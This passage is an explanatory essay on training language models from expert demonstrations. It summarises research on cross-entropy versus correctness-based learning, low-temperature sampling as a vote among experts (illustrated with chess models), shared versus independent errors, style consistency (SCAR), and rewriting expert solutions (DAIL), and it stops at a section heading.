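Learning the mixture of expert answers can be a problem even when all of them are correct. Two physicians can rule out a clot by different methods and both be right, and a mathematical problem can have millions of correct write-ups if differences in wording count. A user needs only one correct answer, so learning how often experts choose each one is extra work, and it may be much harder than learning to answer well.

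*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two assumptions. The usual one is that the experts' behaviour, including how often they use each method and phrase, belongs to a limited set of possibilities. The alternative is that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a limited set, while the experts may choose among correct answers however they like. When the experts are always right, the second assumption is weaker, so a guarantee based on it covers more situations.

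Minimising cross-entropy selects the model that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. This works well under the first assumption but can fail under the second, even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose a case has 20 possible write-ups, 11 of them correct, and the experts always produce the same correct one. A rival rule accepts only that write-up and the nine wrong ones. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the write-ups a rule accepts, the experts' write-up has a probability of 1/10 under the rival rule and 1/11 under the true rule. The rival rule fits better however many demonstrations are added, and the resulting model is right 10% of the time.

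Joshi and colleagues propose a different learner. It starts with a list of candidate rules, each with a weight of 1, and handles one question at a time:

1. It gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it, counting every rule that accepts the answer.
2. It then sees an expert's correct answer, but gets no feedback on its own.
3. It removes every rule that rejects the expert's answer.
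4. It doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects its own answer.

The learner always picks the answer with the most weight behind it, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds, and the total never grows. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the true rule doesn't allow its answer, so that rule's weight doubles. After M mistakes, the true rule has a weight of 2^M. This can't exceed the starting total, so M is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, regardless of how many questions it faces or how many correct answers each one has. A simple majority vote among the rules that still fit can lead to hundreds of mistakes.

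When questions are drawn at random and the target error rate is ε, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules, divided by ε. If the experts are sometimes wrong, the divisor can become ε², and the learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the experts.

Answering correctly can take much less training data than imitating a particular expert. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a model needs no data to answer correctly, but if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data is enough for it to reproduce how often the expert gives each answer.

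These worst-case results show that maximising likelihood can fail, but not how often it does so in real language models, whose architecture and pretraining favour some ways of generalising over others. The learner also has to keep a weight for every candidate rule. If the rules are all the settings of a neural network with N parameters of 32 bits each, there are up to 2^(32N) of them, far too many to list.

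The theory guarantees that the model will do nearly as well as the experts, but how useful that is for the 100 experts depends on why they disagree. If A, B and C are all acceptable, a model that always answers A is always correct, even if it hasn't learned the 50/30/20 split. If only A is right, the experts as a group score 50% on the case, so a guarantee of nearly matching them is of little use.

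## Which errors cancel and which survive

Zhang and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that a model that reproduces the mixture of experts' answers does no better than the average expert at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature can make the model better than every expert if they make different mistakes, or worse than every expert if they make the same ones.

### Low temperature as a vote

At temperature T, the software raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

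p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible answers z. Suppose for now that the model answers with a single token, A, B or C. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives about 66% for A, 24% for B and 11% for C. At a temperature of 0.1 the power is 10 and A gets 99.4%. Near 0, the model answers A practically every time.

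This happens because the odds of A against B, which start at 5 to 3, become (5/3)^(1/T) at temperature T and grow without limit as T shrinks. Any lead grows this way, however small. Answers tied for the lead stay tied and share the samples equally. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for a slightly different temperature formula and point out that it amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Strictly, it is a plurality vote, since the leading answer needs more support than any other but not more than half.

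The vote discards the margin, so splits of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 produce the same output. It also gives no extra weight to experts with better grounds. If A is the right diagnosis, a temperature near 0 raises the model's accuracy on the case from 50% to 100%. If B is right, accuracy falls from 30% to zero, even if the 30 experts who chose B were the only ones who had the discharge letter.

Experts' errors can cancel even when each case has only one write-up, because the model's probabilities for a new patient combine what different experts wrote about similar patients. The result therefore depends on which cases the model treats as similar. If it lumps together two kinds of patient who need different treatment, it will favor, for both, the treatment that suits the more common kind.

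### Scattered and concentrated mistakes

Consider two crowds of 100 experts. In both, 40 experts give the right answer to a question and 60 give a wrong one. In one crowd, the wrong answers are scattered over six options, with 10 experts on each. In the other, all 60 choose the same wrong option. A model that reproduces either mixture has the following chance of answering correctly:

| Temperature | Wrong answers scattered over six options | Wrong answers all on one option |
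|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The individual experts are equally accurate in both crowds, so a developer can't use accuracy alone to decide whether to lower the temperature. The decision depends on whether the right answer has more support than the most popular wrong one. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over m options, the right answer leads once its share exceeds 1/(m + 1), which is about 14% with six wrong options and 50% with one.

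A model near temperature 0 has a score on the whole test equal to the percentage of questions on which the right answer gets the most votes. If 70% of the questions had the scattered pattern and 30% the concentrated one, the score would rise from 40% to 70%, and with the proportions reversed it would fall to 30%. Zhang and colleagues state formally, in Proposition 2, that a model outperforms the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the vote does.

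Independent errors, which differ from expert to expert, tend to produce the scattered pattern. If one physician misreads a dose, another copies a result from the wrong patient and a third overlooks an allergy, they are unlikely to reach the same wrong conclusion. Shared errors produce the concentrated pattern. If most of the experts learned the same outdated formula, they will get the same wrong number.

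Independent errors do not always cancel, though. On a yes-or-no question, all the experts who are wrong give the same answer, even if each errs for a different reason. A vote among many experts then helps only if each is more likely than not to be right. The same applies when a question has many possible answers but one wrong answer is especially tempting.

One expert's mistakes can cancel too. Proposition 3 of Zhang and colleagues covers an expert who picks an answer at random with some probability and otherwise answers correctly. If there are ten options and the expert picks at random 80% of the time, the right answer comes up 28% of the time and each wrong one 8%, so a model trained only on this expert would always be right near temperature 0. Real mistakes are less random. A pathologist who is unsure about a borderline biopsy is usually choosing between two neighbouring diagnoses, and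 the one that appears most often in that pathologist's own reports could easily be wrong.

Proposition 4 extends the result to specialists who are always right in their own field and guess outside it. With ten such specialists and five options, the right answer gets 28% of the mixture's probability and each wrong answer gets 18%. If the model has unlimited data and fits the mixture exactly, as the theory assumes, that lead is enough for a perfect score near temperature 0. With limited data, noise could erase such a small lead.

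### Chess players as a test

Zhang and colleagues introduced this account of low temperature in 2024 and tested it on chess, but the developers of the chess program Maia had described the effect several years earlier. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, built nine versions of Maia to predict human moves, each trained on 12 million games between players in one rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a post on the chess server Lichess, reports that each version plays above the level of its training games. It compares playing Maia 1100, the version trained on the lowest band, to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out. Many human-like blunders remain, according to the post. An archived copy of Maia 1100's Lichess profile shows a rating of 1502.

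Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on public Lichess games from 2023, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models processed each game one character at a time, as plain text listing the moves and the result. The text contained no board diagrams, ratings or rules, so the models had to learn even which moves were legal from examples. To rate a model, the team had it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. The model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

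The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Neither surpassed its players at a temperature of 1, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For 100 games by the 1000-rated model, the team compared each move chosen at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1 in the same position. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits a pattern in which weak players play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at an important moment. Because they blunder in different ways, the sound move is still the most common choice.

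Near temperature 0, the model still chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. If nearly all players at this level misjudge a plan, no vote among them would correct the error. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

They attribute the failure of the 1500-rated model to a lack of diversity in its data. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. To check, they measured how widely players' moves varied in the same position, using normalised entropy:

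normalised entropy = −Σ f(y|x) log₂ f(y|x) / log₂ (number of legal moves)

This measure is 0 when everyone makes the same move and 1 when all legal moves are equally common. It fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500, as the explanation predicts.

Three datasets that fall in the expected order are only modest evidence. The team could measure entropy only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which are mostly openings and endgames, while many decisive blunders happen in the middlegame. A simpler explanation is that a rating of 1500 may be about as well as a small model can play without a view of the board. That would fit the two successful models reaching roughly the same level despite learning from different players. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

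Entropy also can't show whether a vote will succeed, because it measures how much the answers vary and not which one leads. With seven options, the scattered crowd has a normalised entropy of 0.90 and the concentrated crowd 0.35. But a crowd with 60 experts right and 40 on one wrong answer also scores 0.35, and its vote is correct.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments outside chess. In the first, a simulation, five experts labelled points using differently distorted versions of the correct rule. A model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. In the second, several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at low temperatures. This result is less relevant to experts because the experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

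### When the vote is over wording

A chess move takes only a few characters, so picking the most likely characters comes close to picking the most likely move. A reasoning trace is much longer, and the software applies the temperature to each token in turn, so the vote is over the next token and only indirectly over the conclusion.

Suppose 25 of the 50 experts who conclude A begin with a risk score and the other 25 begin with a scan. All 30 who conclude B begin with the patient's recent hospital admission, and all 20 who conclude C begin with the blood tests. If these openings differ from the first token, the most likely one is the hospital admission, at 30%. A model sampled near temperature 0 will begin there, continue as the B experts do and conclude B every time, even though 50 experts conclude A and only 30 conclude B.

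The A-experts lost because their methods varied more, which had nothing to do with the merits of A. The example is artificial, but differences in wording split support in the same way as differences in method. A group with a consistent style has an advantage in written reasoning that it wouldn't have in a count of conclusions.

One way around this is to sample many traces at a temperature of 1 and count their conclusions. If the model reproduces the mixture, A will be the most common conclusion in about 99% of batches of 100 traces. Abreu and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues in which voting over a model's outputs improved its performance. Counting conclusions removes the advantage of uniform wording, but it can't remove an error the experts share, because a wrong conclusion that is most common among the experts will also be most common among the samples.

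### Three ways to surpass the experts

Abreu and colleagues treat voting, which they call denoising, as one of three ways for a model to outperform every expert it learned from. The other two are selection, in which the model relies on different experts for different questions, and generalisation, in which it combines facts that no single expert knows all of.

Their denoising experiment uses the simulated experts who write about invented people and places. For each fact an expert didn't know, the researchers replaced the correct name with another of the same kind, such as a different invented country, making the swaps separately for each expert. Even when each expert knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0.

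The number of experts matters because the correct answer has to be more common than any single wrong one. With 100 experts, about 20 know any given fact, and the other 80 give many different wrong names. With five experts, the chance that at least two know a fact is only 26%. In another 41% of cases, one expert knows it, and that answer probably ties with four different wrong ones. More text from the same five experts would not help, since each would repeat their own mistakes.

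The simulation also guarantees that the mistakes are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail with real experts. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote can't always be trusted. They address this problem with selection, which depends on the condition in their Theorem 2.1 that the better expert tends to be the one who answers.

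To test selection, they divided the invented facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert a different level of accuracy s on each one. An expert wrote down a fact with probability

αs + (1 − α)

where α controls how closely experts keep to what they know. At α = 1, an expert who knows nothing about a topic writes nothing about it. At α = 0.8, the same expert writes down 20% of the facts in the topic, all of them wrong. Accuracy improved steadily as α rose from 0.8 to 1. With enough experts, the model came close to a perfect score even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts.

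The experiment provides limited evidence about shared misconceptions because the researchers again generated each expert's wrong facts separately, so the mistakes could cancel as well as being rare. If experts make the same mistake, selection has to be much stronger. Suppose 10 cardiologists know the right answer to a heart question and 90 other physicians all believe the same wrong one. Near temperature 0, the model gives the right answer only if the cardiologists write more than half of the demonstrations on such questions, so each would have to write, on average, more than nine times as many as each of the other physicians.

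Generalisation is the only one of the three that produces answers none of the experts could have given. One expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that person was born, but none of them could say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on separate facts from different specialists, plus 80,000 examples that each combined two facts from the same specialist. They then tested it on combinations of facts from different specialists.

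The model answered 34% of these correctly, against 20% for a baseline based on which names and relations commonly occur together. It had learned nearly all the separate facts, so the difficulty was in combining them. Rephrasing the separate facts in several ways raised the score to 37%, while rephrasing the combined facts had no effect. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%, because each step then required only a fact that some specialist had supplied.

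That last result is encouraging for training on reasoning traces, since explicit intermediate steps let a model draw on several experts in turn. But the specialists in this experiment never wrote anything false. Real experts sometimes do, and a chain of reasoning that draws on several of them can also include a mistake from each. If each of two steps is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

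### Contradictory mathematics

A vote can pick a winner only if one answer is more common than the others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what happens when the right answer and the wrong one are equally common. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The models learned from this text alone, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

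In one version of the text, the errors were random. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x might be simplified to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and another problem would contain an unrelated error. In the other version, all the errors in each type of problem came from a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c instead of ab + ac. Krestnikov calls these errors coherent, and they are the experiment's closest equivalent to a mistake that experts share.

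The main measure is the share of probability that a model gives to the correct solution, out of the total for the correct solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have written:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong solution i)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the text would give the correct solution 50% of its probability, whether the other 50% went to one wrong solution or was spread over dozens. If the correct solution reliably gets more than 50%, training has made it more probable than its frequency in the text.

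Researchers more often compare the correct solution with a single wrong one, which exaggerates the effect. Problems had 12 possible errors on average. A model that gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and splits the other 0.5 evenly among 12 errors gives each error about 0.04. It doesn't favor the correct solution over the errors as a whole, yet in every pair the correct solution is more likely and has 92% of the pair's total probability. The table below compares the measures. Pair accuracy is how often the correct solution has a higher average log-probability per token than the wrong one.

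| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: pair accuracy | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

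At 86 million parameters, the model assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution against random errors, 9 points above the neutral 50%. On the two pairwise measures, the advantage is 27.6 and 37.4 points, three to four times as large. A second set of problems, built differently, gave 59.4% at the same model size.

The low shares for smaller models don't mean that they favour falsehood, because small models put some probability on solutions that never appeared in the text. Adding up all the possible errors counts this probability against the correct solution. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems with no errors, the share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. This effect could hide a slight advantage for correct solutions in the smaller models.

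The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. The shares were slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. When the two solutions were the same length, the share was 49.3% at 86 million parameters.

When the errors followed a coherent rule, the models favored whichever solution was more common. The smallest model rated the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These pairwise figures are sound because a single rule produces only one wrong solution per problem, so the model's preference for wrong solutions isn't divided among several. Random errors were easier to overcome, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution's neutral share is 20%,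 but its actual share was 36.1% at 86 million parameters.

The difference also appears in the solutions the models write. At temperature 0, models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent ones. Part of this gap comes from the voting effect, since random errors split the half of the probability that goes to wrong solutions, leaving the correct solution the most likely. Pairwise comparisons also reflect this effect. They are a fair guide to which answer a model will rank higher, and are misleading only as a measure of how strongly training favours the truth.

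### A false rule with one exception, and errors a model can predict

Krestnikov's first explanation was based on compression. A correct rule covers many problems, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so a model that compresses its training text should favour the correct rule. By the same reasoning, the correct rule's advantage should grow as the false system gets harder to describe. Krestnikov claimed that it did in an earlier version of the preprint, but withdrew the claim in the current one.

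The claim was based partly on texts with several false rules, one of which the generator picked at random for each problem. Using two false rules instead of one raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%. But the share measured against all the possible errors hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the apparent improvement came from splitting the wrong answers in two.

A second test used one false rule with a growing table of constants to memorise. As the table grew from one constant to 64, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the errors the rule could have produced. Krestnikov also withdraws the claim that coherent errors push the correct solution below chance, which was an effect of length, and the claim that correct solutions have an advantage at every model size.

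Consistency protected the false rules in the main experiments, but it did not protect the rule with one constant, which is also a single consistent false rule. Models still preferred the correct solution 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule makes only the first multiplication wrong and leaves the rest of the working correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

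A further experiment varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. It used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and always measured the correct solution against the same set of about 17 or 18 possible errors. When errors were random, the correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. In another version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets the text added to the answer. A model could learn that pattern, and the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the pattern depended on two or three digits and was harder to learn, the share was just below 50%.

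At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the error that the pattern selected, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that the false answer was more probable than the correct one. The rest of the shortfall came from probability on other errors, which may simply reflect greater uncertainty about the correct solution. The random and patterned texts also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the underlying mathematics.

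The preprint has a single author and uses small models trained on template-generated mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. A model that learned a good deal of medicine before fine-tuning might be less likely to adopt a false rule that contradicts what it learned, or might have picked up the same false rule in pretraining. The contrast between random and coherent errors still deserves attention because it recurred across two sets of problems and several model sizes. A test on Wikipedia text gave a similar result for coherent errors. When half the paragraphs consistently used one name in place of another, such as Japan for France, models showed no preference for the true version.

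### Schools of thought

Members of a school of thought learn from the same teachers and textbooks, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one school mistakenly teaches its physicians to disregard a certain blood test in patients over 70. Their write-ups would apply this rule consistently and reach the same wrong conclusion in similar cases. The patient's age is in the prompt, so the model can also learn when the rule applies. Krestnikov's models did the least to correct errors under these conditions.

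Adding more experts from the same school won't cancel the errors they share. Imagine a question with two possible answers and 99 experts, each with a 60% chance of being right. If they err independently, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they belong to three independent schools of 33, and everyone in a school gives the same answer, there are in effect only three votes, and the majority is right about 65% of the time. Doubling the size of each school would leave that figure at 65%, while having seven schools of equal size would raise it to 71%.

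High agreement can therefore be misleading. If the 50 experts who chose A all trained in the same place, their agreement may be little more evidence for A than one expert's opinion. The same problem affects methods that learn expertise weights from how often experts agree, because members of a large school will confirm one another's mistakes.

Schools can still correct one another if their mistakes differ. Suppose 40 of 100 experts are right and the other 60 belong to six schools of 10, each with its own error. The right answer would still win the vote. A wrong answer can win if the school that holds it is larger than the group with the right answer, or writes more of the demonstrations. Developers are more likely to avoid this by recruiting experts from several traditions than by hiring more people from one, provided that the traditions don't all rely on the same mistaken textbook.

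On a contested question, the vote may have no error to remove. If the two surgeons who disagree about the frail patient come from different schools, a model near temperature 0 will give the answer favored by whichever school is better represented in the data. Hiring different people to write the demonstrations could have reversed that answer.

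## Differences of style, detail and correctness in written reasoning

In a 400-token write-up by one of the 50 experts who conclude A, the diagnosis might take up four tokens. The other 99% reflect the expert's vocabulary and layout, the size of the steps from one line to the next, and habits such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. SFT teaches the model these as well.

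### How experts who agree can give conflicting signals

Suppose two physicians both rule out a clot. One begins with "The risk score" and the other with "A scan". The model gives every possible first token a raw score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. Each demonstration changes the raw scores in proportion to

1 − p for the token the expert wrote, and −p for every other token

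where p is the model's current probability for that token. If "The" and "A" each have a probability of 0.5, the first physician's text raises the score of "The" and lowers that of "A", and the second physician's text does exactly the reverse. The average loss at that position can't fall below 0.69, although neither physician has made a mistake. With only a few dozen demonstrations, chance has a large say in which opening the model favours.

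Differences in step size can also affect accuracy. One physician might write only the total of a risk score, while another adds up the points item by item. A model trained on both will sometimes write the total straight away, and may get it wrong if it can't add the points without writing them out.

Models also learn habits of reasoning from the traces they are trained on. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning traces for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those that reached the right answer. A third model labelled 33.3% of the steps in the DeepSeek-R1 traces as proposing a new idea, against 22.5% in the gpt-oss traces, where more of the steps worked an idea through. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, moved from one new idea to another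 more often when trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces than when trained on the gpt-oss traces.

All four base models scored higher after training on gpt-oss traces than after training on DeepSeek-R1 traces, by 4.8 to 21.0 percentage points on average across five benchmarks. Yet training loss was lower on the DeepSeek-R1 traces, at 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6, so a low loss is a poor guide to which traces will produce the better model.

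Branching seems to explain part of the gap. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.6% when the team discarded the half of the DeepSeek-R1 traces with the most branching words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", and fell to 56.2% when they kept only that half. The gpt-oss traces gave 62.7%, so other differences between the two sources must matter too. Discarding the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so length was not the problem.

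### SCAR and consistent style

Style Consistency-Aware Response Ranking (SCAR) is a method for selecting training examples written in a consistent style. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) divide style into two parts. Linguistic form covers wording, sentence structure, punctuation and layout. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is as a reply to the instruction. For example, answering a question about sorting a list with an obscure algorithm is more surprising than answering with merge sort.

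The team measured form partly by the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. They measured surprisal by perplexity, which rises with a language model's average loss per token on the response. A dataset counts as consistent if these values vary little across responses.

Researchers tested whether consistency helps by preparing three answers to each question. People wrote the first, GPT-3.5 reworded it to produce the second, and GPT-3.5 wrote the third from scratch. They then fine-tuned one model on coding answers and another on answers to general questions.

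| Training answers | Spread of type-token ratio (coding answers) | Coding problems solved at first attempt | Win rate against GPT-4 on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 24.2 | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 8.2 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 31.0% | 5.7% |

The most consistent set of coding answers produced the best model, although GPT-4 rated its correctness at 3.45, slightly below the 3.70 it gave each of the other two sets. But consistency did not make up for poor content. Coding answers written from scratch by the weaker Llama 2 13B were rated only 1.70 for correctness, and the model trained on them solved 26.4% of problems, about the same as the model trained on the human answers.

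Rewriting makes the text more consistent, but it also brings it closer to what language models usually write, which may be easier for a model to learn from. A set of answers by one person with an unusual style would help to separate the two explanations. The win rates also come from another language model's judgments, and that model may prefer prose like its own. The coding scores avoid this problem because they come from running the programs.

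SCAR turns the finding into a selection method. It trains a small network to give each response y to an instruction x a score R(x, y). For every pair in which response a should rank above response b, the loss is

loss = max(0, α − R(x, a) + R(x, b))

where α is the margin by which a should win. With a margin of 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.4 give a loss of 0.4, and training continues to widen the gap until it reaches 1. Answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch should rank above its rewrites, and rewrites above the human originals. A pair counts only if both answers pass a quality threshold. Further loss terms encourage the network to represent form and surprisal separately. The trained network then ranks a new dataset, and developers keep the highest-scoring examples.

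In several tests, training on a small selection of examples worked as well as or better than training on the full set. OLMo-7B, an open model, had a win rate of 3.9% against GPT-4 after training on a full set of 320,000 examples. With 5,000 examples chosen by SCAR it reached 5.6%, and with 2,500 it reached 4.1%. StarCoder, a coding model, scored 37.9% after training on 13,000 examples and 40.1% after training on the best 2,500. On coding answers from Stack Exchange, a quarter of the data matched the full set, but performance dropped with an eighth. When one model had written all the responses, SCAR improved on other selection methods by only about 1 to 3 points.

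SCAR scores a response by how closely it resembles a chat model's writing, not how closely it resembles the other responses. Thirty physicians who all wrote in the same terse style could therefore all rank low, even though their responses were consistent with one another. Surprisal also depends on a response's ideas, not only its prose. If the 20 experts who conclude C rely on an unusual argument, a filter meant for style could remove their conclusion from the data.

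Later work has pursued the alternative explanation, that closeness to the model's own writing helps. *TraceForge* (2026) examines whether a trace in the style of the student model's own family teaches better than the original trace from a stronger model. It cites an earlier method, Trace Inversion, whose synthetic traces sometimes taught better than the originals but gave weaker coding results. Trace Inversion's developers linked those weaker results to mismatched style and format. In the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, however, the traces that were easier to predict taught less, which suggests that closeness doesn't always help. This doesn't refute SCAR, which concerns how much predictability varies within a dataset, not its average level.

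### Human-written and model-written traces

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared human and model traces for the same 50 competition-style mathematics problems. Volunteers with experience of mathematics competitions wrote the human traces, recording their thinking in great detail. The model traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained to write long exploratory traces before answering. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set of traces and tested it on 256 recent competition problems.

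The model solved 19.3% of problems in a single attempt after training on the QwQ traces, but 5.5% after training on the human traces. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the human traces averaged about 2,700 tokens and the model still solved 19.7% after training on QwQ traces that averaged 2,400.

The volunteers revised their solutions three times, first adding shared section headings, then working through simple special cases, and finally reordering the steps to follow the order of discovery. None of the revisions helped, and the scores for the revised versions were 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5%.

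Du and colleagues suggest that the mixture of writers' styles is partly to blame, since a stable pattern is hard to learn from 50 examples by several people. They did not test this by training on one person's solutions alone. The shared headings made the solutions at least superficially more uniform but did not improve the result. Editing the final human version with a language model raised the score to between 7.8% and 10.0%. This fits the hypothesis, but the editing also removed repetition and brought the text closer to model prose. QwQ and Qwen2.5 also come from the same developer, so the QwQ traces may have suited the student for reasons unrelated to the number of writers.

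### Why expert solutions are hard to imitate

Experts usually write for readers who can fill in gaps. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, point out that a solution may give the result of the quadratic formula without the calculation, but a model may need to write out the calculation to get it right. Expert solutions also leave out the false starts and corrections that reasoning models rely on. A model trained to copy these solutions learns to skip steps it still needs.

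Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found a similar problem with short solutions from the public NuminaMath collection. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them lowered its accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 84.8% to 70.4%, while fine-tuning on long QwQ traces raised it to 89.2%.

Mendes and colleagues propose a method called Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning, or DAIL, which has the model rewrite each expert solution before learning from it:

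1. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the problem and the expert's solution. It writes out a full derivation as if solving the problem for the first time.
2. A second use of the frozen model, called the negative reference, receives only a list of intermediate results from the expert's solution, without the reasoning that connects them.
3. The student, which sees only the problem, trains to match the teacher's probabilities along the new trace and to move away from those of the negative reference.

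Reasoning models need a different form of the first step, because a teacher that can see the solution tends to mention it and skip its usual checks. The student therefore proposes each token, and the software keeps it if the teacher gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise the teacher supplies the token. The resulting trace follows the expert's method while keeping much of the student's normal way of working.

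The negative reference deals with a side effect of the rewriting. A teacher that knows where the derivation should end may force it to get there. In one example, the trace drops the irrational part of a result to reach the known answer. Ordinary SFT would teach the student to do the same. The DAIL loss at each token is

loss = KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ KL(student ‖ negative reference)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and γ is 0.1 in the experiments. At any single position, the student's probabilities p that minimise this loss are

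p ∝ (T / N^γ)^(1/(1 − γ))

where T and N are the probabilities from the teacher and the negative reference. Suppose the teacher is evenly split between deriving the next line and jumping to a result, while the negative reference jumps 90% of the time. The best student then derives the line 56% of the time instead of 50%. The correction is small at each token but applies throughout the trace.

The first set of experiments used 417 problems from the AIME, a US high-school competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed each of them in all 32 attempts. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 128 attempts, as reported in the version published at ICML 2026.

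| Test | One attempt: before | One attempt: after | 128 attempts: before | 128 attempts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8 | 6.4 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1 | 4.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

DAIL hardly changed the model's chance of being right on the first try, but it let the model solve more problems when given 128 tries. That helps only if somebody can pick out the right answer from the 128. Ordinary SFT on the same expert solutions, however, left the model worse than no training. So did SFT on solutions that the model wrote after seeing only the final answer, which suggests that the expert's reasoning contributed something the answer alone did not.

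Most of the gain probably came from the rewriting. On BeyondAIME, matching the teacher without the negative reference raised the 128-attempt score from 41% to 44%, and adding the negative reference raised it to 46%. The test has 100 problems, so the second increase is a difference of two problems.

A second set of experiments used 669 proof problems with solutions from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the US Olympiad team. Reasoning models trained on these scored roughly the same as before training, using half as many tokens. The ICML version includes a rerun of this comparison because more than 10% of responses in the first version contained no answer to mark. Across all experiments, DAIL raised 128-attempt scores by up to 31%. It needs a capable model to start with, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, did not improve.

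The experiments suggest that rewriting can remove differences of style while keeping the experts' methods, but neither dataset tests what happens when experts disagree. The proofs come from a single source. The AIME problems often had several solutions by different people, which the teacher saw together and turned into one trace, but each problem has only one right answer.

### Imitating less when the model already succeeds

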